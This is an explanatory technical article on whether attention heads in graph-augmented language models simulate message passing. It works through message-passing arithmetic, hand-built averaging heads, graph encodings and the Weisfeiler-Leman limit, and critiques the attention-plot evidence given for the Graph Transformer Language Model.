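# Do attention heads in graph-augmented language models simulate message passing, and how could one tell?

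## Message passing, attention heads and language models that take graphs

A graph-augmented language model takes both a graph and text as input. The graph may be a citation network, a molecule, a set of linked facts or an abstract drawing of points and lines, and the text may describe its parts or ask a question about it. Language models process sequences, but a graph has no first or last element, so researchers have had to find ways to represent graphs in a form these models can use. Graph neural networks, an older family of systems, take graphs directly. They use message passing, in which every node combines information from its neighbors over several rounds.

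In *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, Vajda (2026) introduced the Graph Transformer Language Model, which takes graphs as input, and reported that its attention heads "implicitly learn to simulate message passing". An attention head is the part of a language model that moves information from one position in the input to another. The idea is plausible because attention heads and graph neural networks do similar arithmetic. But doing similar arithmetic is far from simulating message passing, and we need to write out both procedures to see how large the difference is.

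### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges. Each edge joins two nodes, which are called neighbours. A hop is one step along an edge, so a neighbour of a neighbour is two hops away. For example, a graph might have five nodes, A to E, with edges joining A to B, B to C, and D to E. A, B and C form a path, and no series of hops leads from them to D or E. The graph therefore has two connected components, which are sets of nodes that can all reach one another but no other nodes.

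Programs often store the edges as an adjacency matrix, a square table with a 1 wherever an edge joins the row's node to the column's node.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix by itself counts walks of two steps. The entry for A and C is 0 in the table and 1 in its square, because exactly one such walk, through B, leads from A to C. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, define a node's k-hop neighbourhood this way, as the nodes with a nonzero entry in the k-th power of the matrix. (Since the powers count walks, A belongs to its own two-hop neighbourhood: one can step to B and back.)

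Message passing keeps a vector, a list of numbers, at every node and updates all the vectors in rounds. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, breaks a round into three steps. A message function ψ makes a message for node i out of its own vector and that of each neighbour j. An aggregation ⊕ combines the messages. An update function φ then merges the result with the vector that node i already had:

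$$h_i^{(t+1)} = \phi\Big(h_i^{(t)},\ \bigoplus_{j \in N(i)} \psi\big(h_i^{(t)}, h_j^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(t)}$ is the vector at node i after t rounds and N(i) is the set of its neighbours. In a graph neural network, each layer performs one round, and ψ and φ are usually small neural networks shared by all nodes. Because nodes have no natural order, the aggregation must give the same result whatever the order of the messages, as a sum, mean or maximum does. The textbook chapter *The Graph Neural Network Model* points out that an aggregation that takes a set as its input makes the whole network permutation equivariant, so relabelling the nodes relabels the outputs and changes nothing else.

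None of this requires training. A very simple version keeps one number at each node and, in each round, replaces it with the average of the node's own number and its neighbours' numbers. Start with 6 at A and 0 everywhere else:

| Node | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, B averages 6, 0 and 0 to get 2. C stays at 0 because its only neighbour, B, still held 0 when the round began. Some of A's value reaches C through B in the second round. Information travels at most k hops in k rounds, and this delay is what to look for in any supposed simulation. D and E stay at 0 however long the procedure runs, while A, B and C approach a common value of about 1.71. After enough rounds, the nodes with nonzero values are exactly those in A's component, so a program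 could use these values to determine whether A and C are connected.

### What an attention head computes

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's original vector, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output, so it works as a communication channel between layers. Feed-forward networks process each position separately. Each attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel, which move information between positions.

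A head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j sets how much position i takes in from position j, and the value at j is what it takes in:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

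Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix, which turns the weighted sum into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position i. The fraction on the left is the softmax, which turns raw attention scores into attention weights that are positive and add up to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. A low score makes a weight small but never zero.

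Elhage and colleagues' main observation is that this formula has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine where a head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it moves. A plot of attention weights therefore shows only where the head reads from.

GPT-type models apply a causal mask, which lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with graph neural networks, where each node reads only from its direct neighbours. If a prompt mentions A, B and C once each, in that order, the position for B can read from the position for A, but not the other way round. The averaging in the table needs information to pass in both directions.

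### The argument from form

Joshi makes the similarity between the two formulas exact, starting from the graph attention network, a graph neural network that weights its messages with a softmax over each node's neighbours. The message from node j to node i is $w_{ij} W_V h_j$, the aggregation is a sum, and a feed-forward network can serve as the update. If the softmax and the sum run over all tokens instead of over N(i), the result is a transformer layer. A transformer is therefore a graph neural network on a complete graph, in which an edge joins every pair of nodes. *X-LogSMask* (2026) proves the same result for the standard transformer encoder layer, whose attention has no causal mask. Conversely, blocking attention between all pairs that are not neighbours turns the transformer into a graph attention network.

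For GPT-type models, the mask changes the graph a little. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the attention of a standard language model as a dense graph in which each token attends to all previous ones. Vajda prefers to call such a model a graph transformer on a path graph, where the tokens form the path and positional encodings supply its structure. Both descriptions are defensible, which suggests that the architecture only loosely determines what counts as "the graph".

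The mathematics is fine, but it has no link to the graph in the user's question. The complete graph over tokens has the same shape for a citation network and a recipe of equal length, and the theorem holds even for a transformer with random weights. If the averaging procedure is run on the complete graph over A to E, every node has the value 1.2 after one round, including D and E. This is valid message passing, but it can't show which nodes are connected. Joshi acknowledges this, and counts it as a strength that transformers learn relationships "without being constrained by apriori graphs".

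An appendix to a benchmark study goes further. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs*, tested language models on classifying nodes and predicting edges, and then offered a theoretical account of why the models do well. Their prompts describe a target node and its neighbours in words. At a token i of the target node, the sum inside a head splits into three parts:

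$$\sum_j w_{ij} v_j = \sum_{j \in \text{target}} w_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{neighbours}} w_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{other}} w_{ij} v_j$$

They argue that the middle part corresponds to aggregation and the feed-forward network to the update, so the language model "emulates this two-step process". On their account, instruction tuning, which is further training on questions with their answers, connects this process to the graph, because reducing the error on graph tasks implicitly forces the attention weights to reflect the edges.

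The split doesn't show that attention heads simulate message passing, because it holds for any attention weights, including weights that give the neighbours a thousandth of the total. The argument therefore depends on the step about tuning, which the appendix supports with formulas but not with measurements of attention. Training error constrains a model's answers but doesn't determine how the model reaches them.

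The prompts weaken the argument further. A one-hop prompt contains the target node, its neighbours and the instructions, so the edges have already been used to choose its contents. High attention to neighbours might mean only that there were no other nodes to attend to. The appendix also proposes that a prompt with k-hop neighbours lets the model simulate a k-layer graph neural network in a single pass. But once the text of a two-hop neighbour is in the prompt, a head can attend to it directly, without going through the node in between. In the five-node example, C would receive A's 6 in the first round, which message passing rules out.

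The same benchmark does contain evidence that tuned models use structure. Wang, Dai and colleagues removed all the text attached to nodes, leaving only ID numbers. With two-hop prompts, a tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters could still tell whether an edge joined two nodes in about 95% of cases on average, against 82% before tuning and 50% for guessing. But the model could have learned to notice when the same IDs appear in both nodes' lists of neighbors, which doesn't require relaying information from node to node.

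### Weak, middle and strong claims

"Simulates message passing" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to keep them apart.

The weak claim is that attention has the form of message passing. The equivalence argument establishes this for every transformer, so it provides no information specific to any one of them.

The middle claim is that a head's attention weights follow the input graph. The position for B puts most of its weight on A and C and almost none on D and E, and the weights change to match when the edges change. Only measurement can establish this, because the architecture does not guarantee it. El and colleagues trained small graph transformers in which every node could attend to every other, and the learned attention patterns tended not to correlate with the input graph. Guan and colleagues also found a poor match between the graph and the attention among node tokens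 in fine-tuned language models.

According to the strong claim, information moves along edges round by round, and the model's answer depends on this movement. For the five nodes, it predicts that after the first round the position for B carries a trace of A's value and the position for C does not. After the second round, the position for C should carry it too. Erasing the trace at B between the two rounds should keep it from reaching C and worsen the model's answer to whether A and C are connected.

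The middle claim can be true while the strong one is false. Where a head attends is separate from what it moves, so a head may attend along the edges but move vectors that no later layer uses. Each head also acts only once, in one layer, so it can perform at most one round of message passing. Two rounds require heads in at least two successive layers, with the later heads using what the earlier ones moved, and a single head's attention map cannot show whether this happens.

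### How a graph enters a language model

How much any of these claims would explain depends partly on how the graph is given to the model. The simplest way is to list its nodes and edges in words in the prompt. *Talk like a Graph* (2023) compared several such encodings and found that the choice of encoding significantly affects how well models reason about graphs. This method leaves the model unchanged, but it is wordy. Wang, Hu and colleagues note in their *Position* article that a single node or edge may need a sentence or even a paragraph.

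A second route uses graph tokens, which are vectors that represent nodes or parts of a graph and are placed in the prompt like words. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which an encoder turns the graph into vectors and a learned projector maps them into the language model's input space. LLaGA and TEA-GLM are two examples. In some of these systems the encoder is a graph neural network, so the message passing may be finished before the language model runs.

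The remaining route, structural bias, adds a number $b_{ij}$ to each attention score, making it $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + b_{ij}$. The number depends on where the two nodes lie in the graph. In one variant that El and colleagues trained, it is 1 divided by the length of the shortest path between the nodes. The Graph Transformer Language Model learns its biases from several descriptions of the graph. GaLA, the method in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026), maps distances between nodes onto pairs of text tokens and keeps the language model's own weights frozen. Because the bias gives every head direct information about the graph, attention that follows the graph is much less surprising here than in a model that has to infer the edges from text. Structural bias therefore nearly guarantees the middle claim, but it leaves the strong claim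 as open as before.

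## How an attention head can be built to average over a node's neighbours

An attention head with hand-chosen weights can average over a node's neighbours, which amounts to one round of message passing. The two known methods are to add a structural bias to the attention scores, or to put enough information about the edges into the node vectors for the head to compute which nodes are adjacent. Both show that such a head can exist, but not that training produces one. Their requirements suggest where a trained version would fail.

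### Building the edges into the attention scores

*Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?* (Ying, Cai and colleagues, 2021) introduced Graphormer, a transformer for graphs with a learned structural bias for each shortest-path distance. An appendix gives the settings for a head that averages over a node's neighbours. The query and key matrices are zero, so the attention weights don't depend on the nodes' contents. The value matrix is the identity, so the head passes vectors on unchanged. The bias is 0 at distance 1 and minus infinity at every other distance. The softmax therefore gives each neighbour a weight of 1 divided by the number of neighbours, and gives all other nodes a weight of zero.

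Training cannot reach minus infinity, so replace it with −c for some finite c. In a graph of n nodes, the neighbours' share of the total weight is then

$$\frac{d}{d + (n-d)\,e^{-c}}$$

and the rest leaks to nodes that are not neighbours. For a node with four neighbours, the formula gives these shares:

| | c = 5 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 100 | 0.86 | 0.999 |
| n = 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

A bias that works well on a small graph can therefore fail on a large one. To keep the share constant, c must increase by about 4.6 for every hundredfold increase in n.

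The leak also affects the five-node example, where A starts with 6 and all other nodes with 0. Here the node itself also gets a bias of 0, so that the head reproduces the averaging procedure from the earlier table, and c is 5. After one round, C holds 0.02 instead of 0, and so does D, which has no path to A. After two rounds, C holds about 1 and D only 0.04, so a threshold would still separate them. But every node now receives a little from every other node, so after enough rounds all five approach the same value and the test for connected components fails.

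Score gaps in existing models give some idea of how large c is likely to be. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every attention weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the input grows. They also fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's open language models, Gemma 2B and 7B, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The average gap was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger, with maxima of 14.78 and 32.74. With c at 5.7, four neighbours among 4,000 positions would together get only 23% of the weight. However, these gaps come from queries and keys, and a structural bias is a separate parameter that could grow larger.

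The formula assumes that all nodes have equal content scores, which is unrealistic in a pretrained language model. If a distant node's content score is 5 units higher than a neighbour's, the difference cancels a bias of −5.

### Letting the head recover the edges from the node vectors

A standard transformer has no structural bias, so any information about edges must come from the vectors. Müller and Morris (2024), in *Aligning Transformers with Weisfeiler-Leman*, call a node encoding adjacency-identifying if some choice of query and key matrices gives the highest score in each node's row to its neighbours and to no other node. Scaling up those scores pushes the softmax weights towards 1/d for each of the d neighbours and 0 for all other nodes.

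The graph Laplacian provides such an encoding. It is a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever an edge joins two nodes. Its eigenvectors are the vectors that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalues are the factors by which it does so. If $V_{uk}$ is the entry for node u in the k-th eigenvector (scaled to length 1) and $\lambda_k$ is the matching eigenvalue, then for two different nodes u and v

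$$A_{uv} = -\sum_k \lambda_k V_{uk} V_{vk}$$

where $A_{uv}$ is their entry in the adjacency matrix. Every term multiplies a number stored at u by a number stored at v, so the sum is a dot product, which is what a head computes from a query and a key. In the five-node graph, B would give a score of 1 to A and C, 0 to D and E, and −2 to itself. Multiplying these scores by c puts non-neighbours at least c below the neighbours, as the bias did.

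The eigenvalues change from graph to graph while the head's matrices stay fixed, so a small network has to multiply the eigenvector entries by the eigenvalues before the head can use them. Müller and Morris prove that two encodings of this kind identify adjacency to within any chosen error.

Sharp attention is harder to achieve here than with a bias. Veličković and colleagues show that the size of the query and key matrices and the lengths of the vectors limit the gap between scores, so a large c requires large weights. The residual stream must also preserve the encodings through every layer meant to perform a round, while the rest of each vector changes.

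### The Weisfeiler-Leman test

An average over neighbours is a weak form of message passing. Researchers usually measure its strength against the Weisfeiler-Leman test, also called colour refinement, which checks whether two graphs could be the same graph with its nodes renamed. Every node starts with a colour that depends only on its label. In each round, two nodes get the same new colour exactly when they have the same old colour and the same number of neighbours of each old colour. If the two graphs ever differ in how many nodes have some colour, they are different graphs.

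In the five-node graph without labels, all nodes start with the same colour. After one round, B differs from the rest because only B has two neighbours. After two rounds, A and C, which are next to B, differ from D and E, and further rounds change nothing. The test can't distinguish some graphs. For example, every node in a ring of six nodes and in two separate triangles has exactly two neighbours, so all the nodes keep the same colour, even though only the ring is connected.

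Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that ordinary message passing can't distinguish any graphs that this test fails to distinguish. The reason is simple. Suppose two nodes with the same colour have always had the same vector up to some round. If they share a colour after the next round as well, they had the same old colour and the same collection of neighbour colours, hence the same old vector and the same collection of incoming vectors. The message, aggregation and update functions receive identical inputs and must return identical outputs. (Marking one node, as the averaging example did by placing 6 at A, gives that node its own starting colour and can break such ties.)

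A network reaches this limit only if its aggregation and update never map two different neighbourhoods to the same result, but averaging often does. Two neighbours with values 3 and 5 average to 4, and so do four neighbours with values 3, 3, 5 and 5. If all five nodes in the example start with the same vector, averaging leaves them all the same, so the hand-built head fails at the first round of colour refinement and never distinguishes B from the other nodes.

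A sum distinguishes those two neighbourhoods, giving 8 for one and 16 for the other, although it gives the same result for 3 and 5 as for 4 and 4. Xu and colleagues show that a sum can distinguish any two different neighbourhoods if a suitable function encodes each value first, at least when the inputs come from a countable set and the neighbourhoods have bounded size. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) adds that no such encoding can do the same for the mean or the maximum.

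The choice of aggregation can matter a lot on real data. *When Design Rules Break* (2026) compared versions of one graph neural network on seven datasets where a neighbour's label is highly informative about a node's own. Average accuracy was 0.534 with a mean, 0.796 with a sum and 0.783 with a maximum. The mean discards the number of neighbours, but that can't fully explain its lower accuracy, since the maximum discards it too and did almost as well as the sum.

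### Getting the counts back

A transformer can recover the sum from the average if each node's input includes its number of neighbours. Graphormer and Müller and Morris's model both include this number, and a feed-forward network then multiplies the average by it. Müller and Morris prove that, with this addition, a transformer with a single head per layer can match colour refinement round for round, meaning that two nodes have the same vector after layer t exactly when they have the same colour after round t.

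The head can also count the positions it selects if the input includes a token that is always the same, such as the start-of-text marker in many language models. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) and *Tracr* (2023) both describe this method. The first introduced a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, including a command that counts how many positions a head selects. *Tracr* compiles such programs into transformer weights.

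If the head attends equally to the d neighbours and the constant token, and one entry of the value vector is 1 for the constant token and 0 for every node, the head outputs 1/(d+1) in that entry. A feed-forward network can compute d from this. It can also recover the sum of the neighbours' values, because the head also outputs that sum divided by d+1. For values 3 and 5, the head outputs 8/3 and 1/3, and their ratio is 8. For 3, 3, 5 and 5, it outputs 16/5 and 1/5, and their ratio is 16.

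Counting is more sensitive to leakage than averaging. With a finite bias c, the recovered number is $d + (n-d)e^{-c}$ instead of d. For 100 nodes and four neighbours, c = 5 gives 4.65, which rounds to 5 instead of 4, while c = 10 gives 4.004. The trick also affects how to read an attention map, since heavy attention to a token outside the graph might be part of the computation.

Numerical precision also affects what attention can compute. Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic*, analysed graph transformers without positional encodings. With exact real numbers, attention over all nodes can determine whether more nodes carry label p than label q, but not whether at least ten nodes carry p. With floating-point numbers, which computers use, it can determine the second but not the first. Their proofs for the floating-point case rely on underflow,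 the rounding of very small numbers to zero. Underflow would also remove the leak from the bias construction, but in the common 32-bit format c would have to be roughly 100, far above the typical score gaps in Gemma.

### What different encodings of the graph permit

The encoding construction needs node vectors from which a head can recover edges, and not all popular encodings provide them. Bechler-Speicher, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared three encodings in *Lost in Tokenization*. Adjacency tokens contain each node's row of the adjacency matrix. Spectral tokens contain the node's entries in the Laplacian eigenvectors, together with the eigenvalues. Random-walk tokens contain the probabilities that a random walk starting at the node is back there after one step, two steps and so on.

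Random-walk tokens lose information however long the walks are. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues construct two 12-node graphs with identical tokens, only one of which can be drawn on paper without crossing edges. No transformer that receives only these tokens can tell the graphs apart, whatever its depth or width. In the five-node graph, a walk from B, D or E is always back where it started after an even number of steps. All three nodes therefore have the same token, so an averaging head cannot use the tokens to identify B as A's neighbour. The Graph Transformer Language Model avoids this problem because, as Vajda describes, its random-walk bias uses the probabilities of walking from one node to another, and the one-step probability is above zero only for neighbours.

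Adjacency tokens contain the whole graph but make some questions about longer routes expensive. One example is whether a node lies on a closed walk of k steps. Random-walk tokens answer this in a constant number of layers, since the probability is already in the input. For adjacency tokens, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues state that the number of layers must grow at least with the logarithm of k, and they state a similar bound for graph connectivity. Their proofs, which rest on standard conjectures in complexity theory, only rule out a constant number of layers, so the logarithm itself doesn't follow from them. (Matrix powering, which checks connectivity by repeated multiplication, has a depth limit of its own.)

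To count triangles from compressed adjacency rows, a model needs the product of its token width, numerical precision, heads and layers to grow at least in proportion to n. Compressing spectral tokens by dropping just two eigenvalues can make a graph with no triangles look identical to one with n − 2 triangles.

Full spectral tokens have the opposite strengths to adjacency tokens. In a training experiment on connectivity, a one-layer transformer solved the task perfectly from spectral tokens at every size up to 256 nodes, while models given adjacency tokens fell to near chance at 128 nodes and above. One layer allows at most one round of message passing, so the spectral model cannot have moved information step by step across the graph. The answer could instead be read from the number of zero eigenvalues of the Laplacian, which equals the number of connected components. Correct answers alone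 therefore don't show that a model passes messages. The Graph Transformer Language Model receives biases computed from shortest paths, multi-step walks and a version of the Laplacian, so it too gets multi-hop information before its first layer runs.

Reading individual edges from spectral tokens is possible, as the dot product above shows, but harder. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer needs weights or attention scores that grow with the largest number of neighbours any node has. Adding layers divides this growth among them but doesn't eliminate it. When they trained such a model to predict edges, their measure of the largest possible attention score rose to about a billion, attention collapsed onto very few positions, and the gradients, the signals that drive learning, shrank by four to five orders of magnitude. With adjacency tokens, training stayed stable.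 Part of the problem is that raw eigenvalues grow with the graph, so a normalised Laplacian might work better.

### From a construction to trained weights

That last experiment shows that a proof that suitable weights exist may be little evidence that training will find them. Müller and Morris prove that such weights exist for spectral encodings, but Bechler-Speicher and colleagues find that gradient descent gets stuck before the model learns to read edges from raw spectral tokens.

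Müller and Morris's own results on molecules show a milder version of the gap. Their transformer with one type of spectral encoding had an average error of 0.124 on a chemistry dataset when trained from scratch, and 0.101 when first trained on a much larger set of molecules. The architecture was the same in both cases, and so was what it could express in principle. A provably more expressive version that started from the same pretrained weights had an error of 0.114, higher than the less expressive version's 0.101.

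Training may also not produce a neighbour average, because a model will learn that setting, out of many possible ones, only if it lowers the error. El and colleagues found that restricting attention to neighbours gave the best accuracy on two citation networks, where linked papers tend to share a topic. Unrestricted attention did better on three small collections of university webpages, where linked pages usually belong to different categories.

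Even a head that learns to average may do so only on graph sizes like those in its training. Veličković and colleagues trained a single head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. It attended sharply to the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread towards uniform as they repeatedly doubled the number of items. The leakage formula predicts the same spreading for a head with a fixed c, so graphs much larger than those in training are a good test of such a head.

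The Graph Transformer Language Model has a separate learned table of distance biases for every head in every layer. Training could therefore produce a head similar to Graphormer's hand-built one, with a high value for neighbours and low values for everything further away. Finding out whether it did requires examining the trained model.

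## The Graph Transformer Language Model and its evidence for simulated message passing

After training the Graph Transformer Language Model to answer whether two nodes belong to the same group, Vajda plotted one head's attention weights on one small graph. The weights were near zero between groups and higher within them. This plot is the main evidence for the claim about simulated message passing. The paper also reports much larger tests of the model's answers, which are stronger experiments but don't examine any head. The paper has two versions, and the numbers below come from the second unless otherwise noted.

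### The attention score, term by term

The model is built on an existing language model, usually Llama-3.2-1B, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters. Every node has a text, which can be a single letter or a whole abstract, and the program joins these texts into one sequence. For token i in node u and token j in node v, a head computes the score

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{\text{SPD}}(u,v) + b_{\text{RRWP}}(u,v) + b_{\text{Mag}}(u,v)$$

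The first term is the ordinary match between query and key. The other terms are structural biases that depend only on the two nodes, so every token in u gets the same bias towards every token in v. These biases are zero when u and v are the same node, which leaves attention inside a node as it was in Llama. The softmax runs over tokens, so a head averages over tokens rather than nodes. If all scores are equal, a neighbour with twenty tokens gets ten times the weight of one with two.

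The shortest-path bias $b_{\text{SPD}}$ comes from a table with one learned number for each distance, up to a maximum of 8. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 32 heads, and with a separate table for each of these 512 heads, the model has 4,096 such numbers. *Graph Language Models* (2024) had already taken a similar approach. It starts from the biases that some language models learn for distances between words and replaces those distances with distances in a graph.

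The random-walk bias $b_{\text{RRWP}}$ is based on a walker that starts at u and moves to a random neighbour at each step. The program computes the probability that the walker is at v after each number of steps from 0 to 15, and a small network in each layer turns these 16 probabilities into one bias per head. The same probabilities describe a simple form of message passing in which every node repeatedly replaces its value with the mean of its neighbours' values. After k rounds, the weight of v's starting value in u's value equals the probability that a walker from u is at v after k steps. Before the language model processes anything, the program has therefore computed where fifteen rounds of averaging would carry information.

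The last bias, $b_{\text{Mag}}$, uses the magnetic Laplacian, a version of the graph Laplacian that also records the direction of edges. It does so with complex numbers. With Vajda's settings, a two-way link counts as 1, and a one-way edge from u to v counts as $\sqrt{-1}/2$ in u's row and as $-\sqrt{-1}/2$ in v's row, before the matrix is scaled by the nodes' numbers of neighbours. From its eigenvectors V and eigenvalues λ, the program computes

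$$K_{uv} = \sum_k \phi(\lambda_k)\, V_{uk}\, \overline{V_{vk}}$$

where the bar marks the complex conjugate. This has the same form as the formula that recovers edges from ordinary Laplacian eigenvectors, with a learned function φ in place of −λ. The model learns 32 such functions, and another small network turns the results into a bias for each head.

The choice of φ determines what the sum expresses. In a graph with only two-way links, φ(λ) = 1 − λ makes the sum nonzero exactly for neighbours, and (1 − λ)² does the same for pairs that a two-step walk can join. A function that is 1 at λ = 0 and 0 everywhere else makes it nonzero exactly for pairs in the same connected component. Vajda's φ is a small network, so it could only approximate some of these functions, but the same bias could in principle filter for neighbours or for whole components.

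Together, the three biases have 173,056 trainable parameters, around 0.015% of the base model.

### Position numbers and two-way attention

Llama normally numbers tokens from the start of the sequence and rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on these numbers. The Graph Transformer Language Model restarts the count at zero in every node. It also drops the causal mask for the context nodes, so their tokens can attend to one another in both directions. Tokens in the target node, where the model generates its answer, can attend to all the context nodes and to earlier tokens in their own node, but the context nodes can't attend to the target node.

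As a result, the order in which the program lists the context nodes doesn't affect the answer. Vajda proved this and checked it numerically. Shuffling the nodes changed the model's raw output scores by at most about 0.00003, which is rounding error. If the graph is a single node, the model reduces to the original Llama.

These changes remove one obstacle to message passing, because the position for B can now read from both A and C wherever they are in the sequence. They also affect the experiment behind the claim. If the question is in the target node, the context nodes have no access to it, so what they exchange can't depend on which pair the question is about.

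### One head on one graph

For that experiment, Vajda generated random graphs with two or more components and gave each node a random letter as its only text. An additional prompt node contained the question "Are the nodes {x} and {y} connected?" and had directed edges to those two nodes. The answer was yes for half of the questions. Vajda froze all of Llama's weights, trained only the 173,056 bias parameters, and reports close to 100% accuracy.

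The letters contain no information about edges, so the model must have got it from the biases. The result therefore shows that Llama's frozen weights can use the information the biases convey. Because the weights were frozen, training could change only where a head reads from, not what it moves. If these heads pass messages, the messages consist of whatever Llama's pretrained matrices already extracted from a letter.

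Vajda then examined the attention weights on one synthetic example. In the published plot, nodes K and U have almost no attention to or from the other nodes, while weights within a clique are higher. According to the appendix, the plot shows the "one specific attention head which best illustrated the point". Many other heads also had attention patterns related to the graph, including what Vajda calls the inverse of message passing, where unconnected nodes have high weights.

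This supports the middle claim, that attention weights follow the input graph, for one head out of 512 on one graph. Vajda doesn't count such heads, so we can't tell how common they are. Vajda also doesn't compare the head with the untrained model. That comparison is needed because the biases depend on the graph even when their parameters are random. Before training, a head whose random table favours distance 1 will already attend more within groups, and one whose table disfavours it will attend more across them. The 512 heads should include many of both kinds.

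Random preferences are probably weak, though, and the near-zero weights in the plot require a fairly large gap between scores. A gap of 5 reduces a weight by a factor of about 150. So training probably did shape the head in the plot. Many other heads also had some graph-like pattern, or its inverse, but that is weak evidence without a baseline.

The inverse pattern is also a problem for the message-passing interpretation, because a head with that pattern moves information only between nodes that no path joins, which is the opposite of what message passing does. But if any signal that differs between connected and unconnected pairs is enough, both patterns are equally useful. One would therefore expect a mixture of the two if heads were looking up connectivity in the biases.

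*Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* (Shin, Jeong and Han, 2026) studies a different graph transformer and combines attention maps with probes, which test what a model's internal states contain, and activation patching, which tests whether its answers depend on those states. Vajda reports neither test. In the appendix, Vajda concludes only that the architecture "has the capacity for simulating the functionalities of dedicated GNNs" (graph neural networks). The abstract makes the stronger claim that the heads do learn to simulate message passing and that this explains the model's strength on algorithmic tasks.

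### The biases may already contain the answer

The main alternative explanation is that a conventional program worked out which nodes are connected, and the heads only had to read the result. The five-node graph from earlier, with two-way edges joining A to B, B to C and D to E, shows how much information the biases receive:

| Pair | Shortest path | Walk probability after 1, 2, 3, 4 steps | $K_{uv}$ with φ = 1 at λ = 0 only |
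|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.35 |
| A and C | 2 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A and D | none | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Every column distinguishes the pair A and D from the connected pairs. A head in the first layer could use any column to tell that A and C are connected, before any information has passed through B. Vajda also notes, in an appendix on knowledge graphs, that the structural encodings treat a node without edges as a separate component.

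Other work on graph transformers often presents structural bias as an alternative to message passing. The survey *Graph Transformers* (2024) describes structural bias as a way to bring graph structure into attention "without message-passing", although it says a bias that limits attention to a node's neighbourhood is analogous to message passing. Vajda's summary of earlier work also describes the shortest-path bias as working "without message passing".

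The task may also be too easy to require several rounds of message passing. In the paper's main text, the task is to decide whether two nodes belong to the same "fully-connected clique", a set of nodes in which every pair is joined by an edge. The appendix also mentions cliques, but defines the positive examples as pairs that "share a connected component" (the first version of the appendix mentioned only components). These descriptions agree if every component in the dataset is a clique. In that case, two nodes are connected exactly when they are neighbours, so one hop is always enough.

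When every component of a graph is a clique, a head that attends to neighbours has the same attention map as a head that attends to everything in its component, so a plot of attention can't distinguish them. On a path from A through B to C, the first head would let A read only from B, while the second would also let A read directly from C. Only the first performs a round of message passing on the input graph.

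### How the prompt node affects the distances

The prompt node has edges to both nodes in the question, so if the question is about A and D, a route through the prompt node might connect them. The appendix doesn't explain whether the distances include this route, but in a graph made of cliques the answer is available either way.

If the program follows the direction of edges and the prompt node's edges point towards A and D, no path can pass through the prompt node because no edge leads into it. A and D therefore remain unreachable from each other. If the program ignores direction, A and D are two hops apart through the prompt node, but two nodes in the same clique are one hop apart. The path through the prompt node would hide the answer only in components that are not cliques, where a connected pair such as A and C could also be two hops apart.

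The program probably follows the direction of links. In a separate test that Vajda calls needle-in-a-graph, a question node has links to every content node, so if the program ignored direction, all content nodes would be within two hops of one another. But Vajda reports that about $2^k$ nodes are at distance $k$ from the starting node.

The random-walk bias provides an even more direct lookup. Suppose the prompt node has outgoing edges to A and B. A walker can't stay where it is, so a two-step walk from the prompt node to A must go through B, and its probability is positive only if an edge leads from B to A. In the five-node graph, this probability is 1/4, while the corresponding probability for a question about A and D is 0.

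This number goes directly into the attention score between A and the prompt node, where the model writes its answer. A head could attend strongly to A when the number is positive and weakly when it is zero, and later layers could turn the difference into yes or no. No information would have to pass between A and B. The lookup is less simple, but still possible, for pairs in the same component that are not neighbours. The head would have to distinguish two positive values, because the three-step probability from the prompt node to A is 1/2 if the question is about A and C, and 1/4 if it is about A and D.

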